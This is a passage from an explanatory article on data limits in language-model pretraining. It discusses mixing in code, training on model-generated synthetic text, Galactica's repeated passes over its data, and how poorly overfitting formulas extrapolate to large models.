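A developer who runs out of unique text can also add other data, such as code. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of a model's training text with Python code and found no loss of performance on natural-language tasks. Doubling the data with code and then making four passes would give eight times as many training tokens. They expected this to work about as well as eight times as much unique data, though that holds only for the tasks they tested.

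Another source is synthetic text, which is written by a model. A model can generate as much of it as needed, but if that model learned only from the original collection, the text contains no new facts about the world. *Pre-training under infinite compute* shows that such text can still help. The researchers had a combination of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained a single new model of that size on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens. Its loss was 3.36 nats, compared with 3.57 for the best single model of that size trained on the original text alone and 3.32 for the eight models combined.

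A model trained partly on text generated by a single teacher model of the same size did better than the teacher, although other studies had found that models get worse when they train on the output of models. The researchers attribute the improvement to keeping the original text in the mixture. The result also makes "unique tokens" a less reliable measure of how much a model has to learn from, because the generated text raised the count without adding information.

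### From small experiments to leading models

Most of the recent evidence comes from very small models. *Pre-training under infinite compute* trained models from scratch on text collections of up to 1.6 billion tokens. Qwen3's training set was over 20,000 times larger. Min's largest collection had 3 billion tokens. The experiments cover the high ratios of parameters to tokens that matter for overfitting, but the constants they produce may not hold for models thousands of times larger.

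The best check at a larger scale is Galactica, a family of models that Meta trained mainly on scientific text. The largest had 120 billion parameters and was trained for 4.25 passes over 106 billion unique tokens. Its loss on held-out text kept falling throughout training, and its results on other tasks kept improving, even though it had more parameters per unique token than GPT-3 and repeated all its text, both of which should make overfitting more likely. Meta did not train a comparison model on new text, so we don't know how much the repetition hurt performance.

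Galactica also shows how unreliable the new formulas are at this scale. With the constants from the example above, the simple formula predicts that the largest model would start to get worse after about a pass and a half. When the same researchers fitted their formula to Muennighoff's runs, the overfitting constant P was eight times smaller. With the constants from that fit, the formula predicts that Galactica's loss would keep falling until about the thirteenth pass. The second prediction matches what happened, but the two sets of experiments differ too much for a developer to work out from them how many passes a leading model can train for before it gets worse.

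In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues knew of no other large language models whose developers had deliberately made several passes through the whole collection. Repeating only part of it is more common. OpenAI and DeepMind both disclosed repeating Wikipedia, and *Prescriptive Scaling Laws* cites the open model Olmo 3 for repeating selected high-quality text. None of these disclosures shows what many passes through trillions of tokens would do to a model the size of today's leading ones.

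Training time may become a limit before overfitting does. Min extrapolated her results to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens. The loss would keep falling for about 214 passes through the text, but the small updates have to run one after another, so training would take 22.6 years on 6,144 of Nvidia's H100 chips. She offers these numbers only as an illustration. A developer with a deadline would have to use larger updates or stop much earlier, and accept a higher loss than they could reach with more time.
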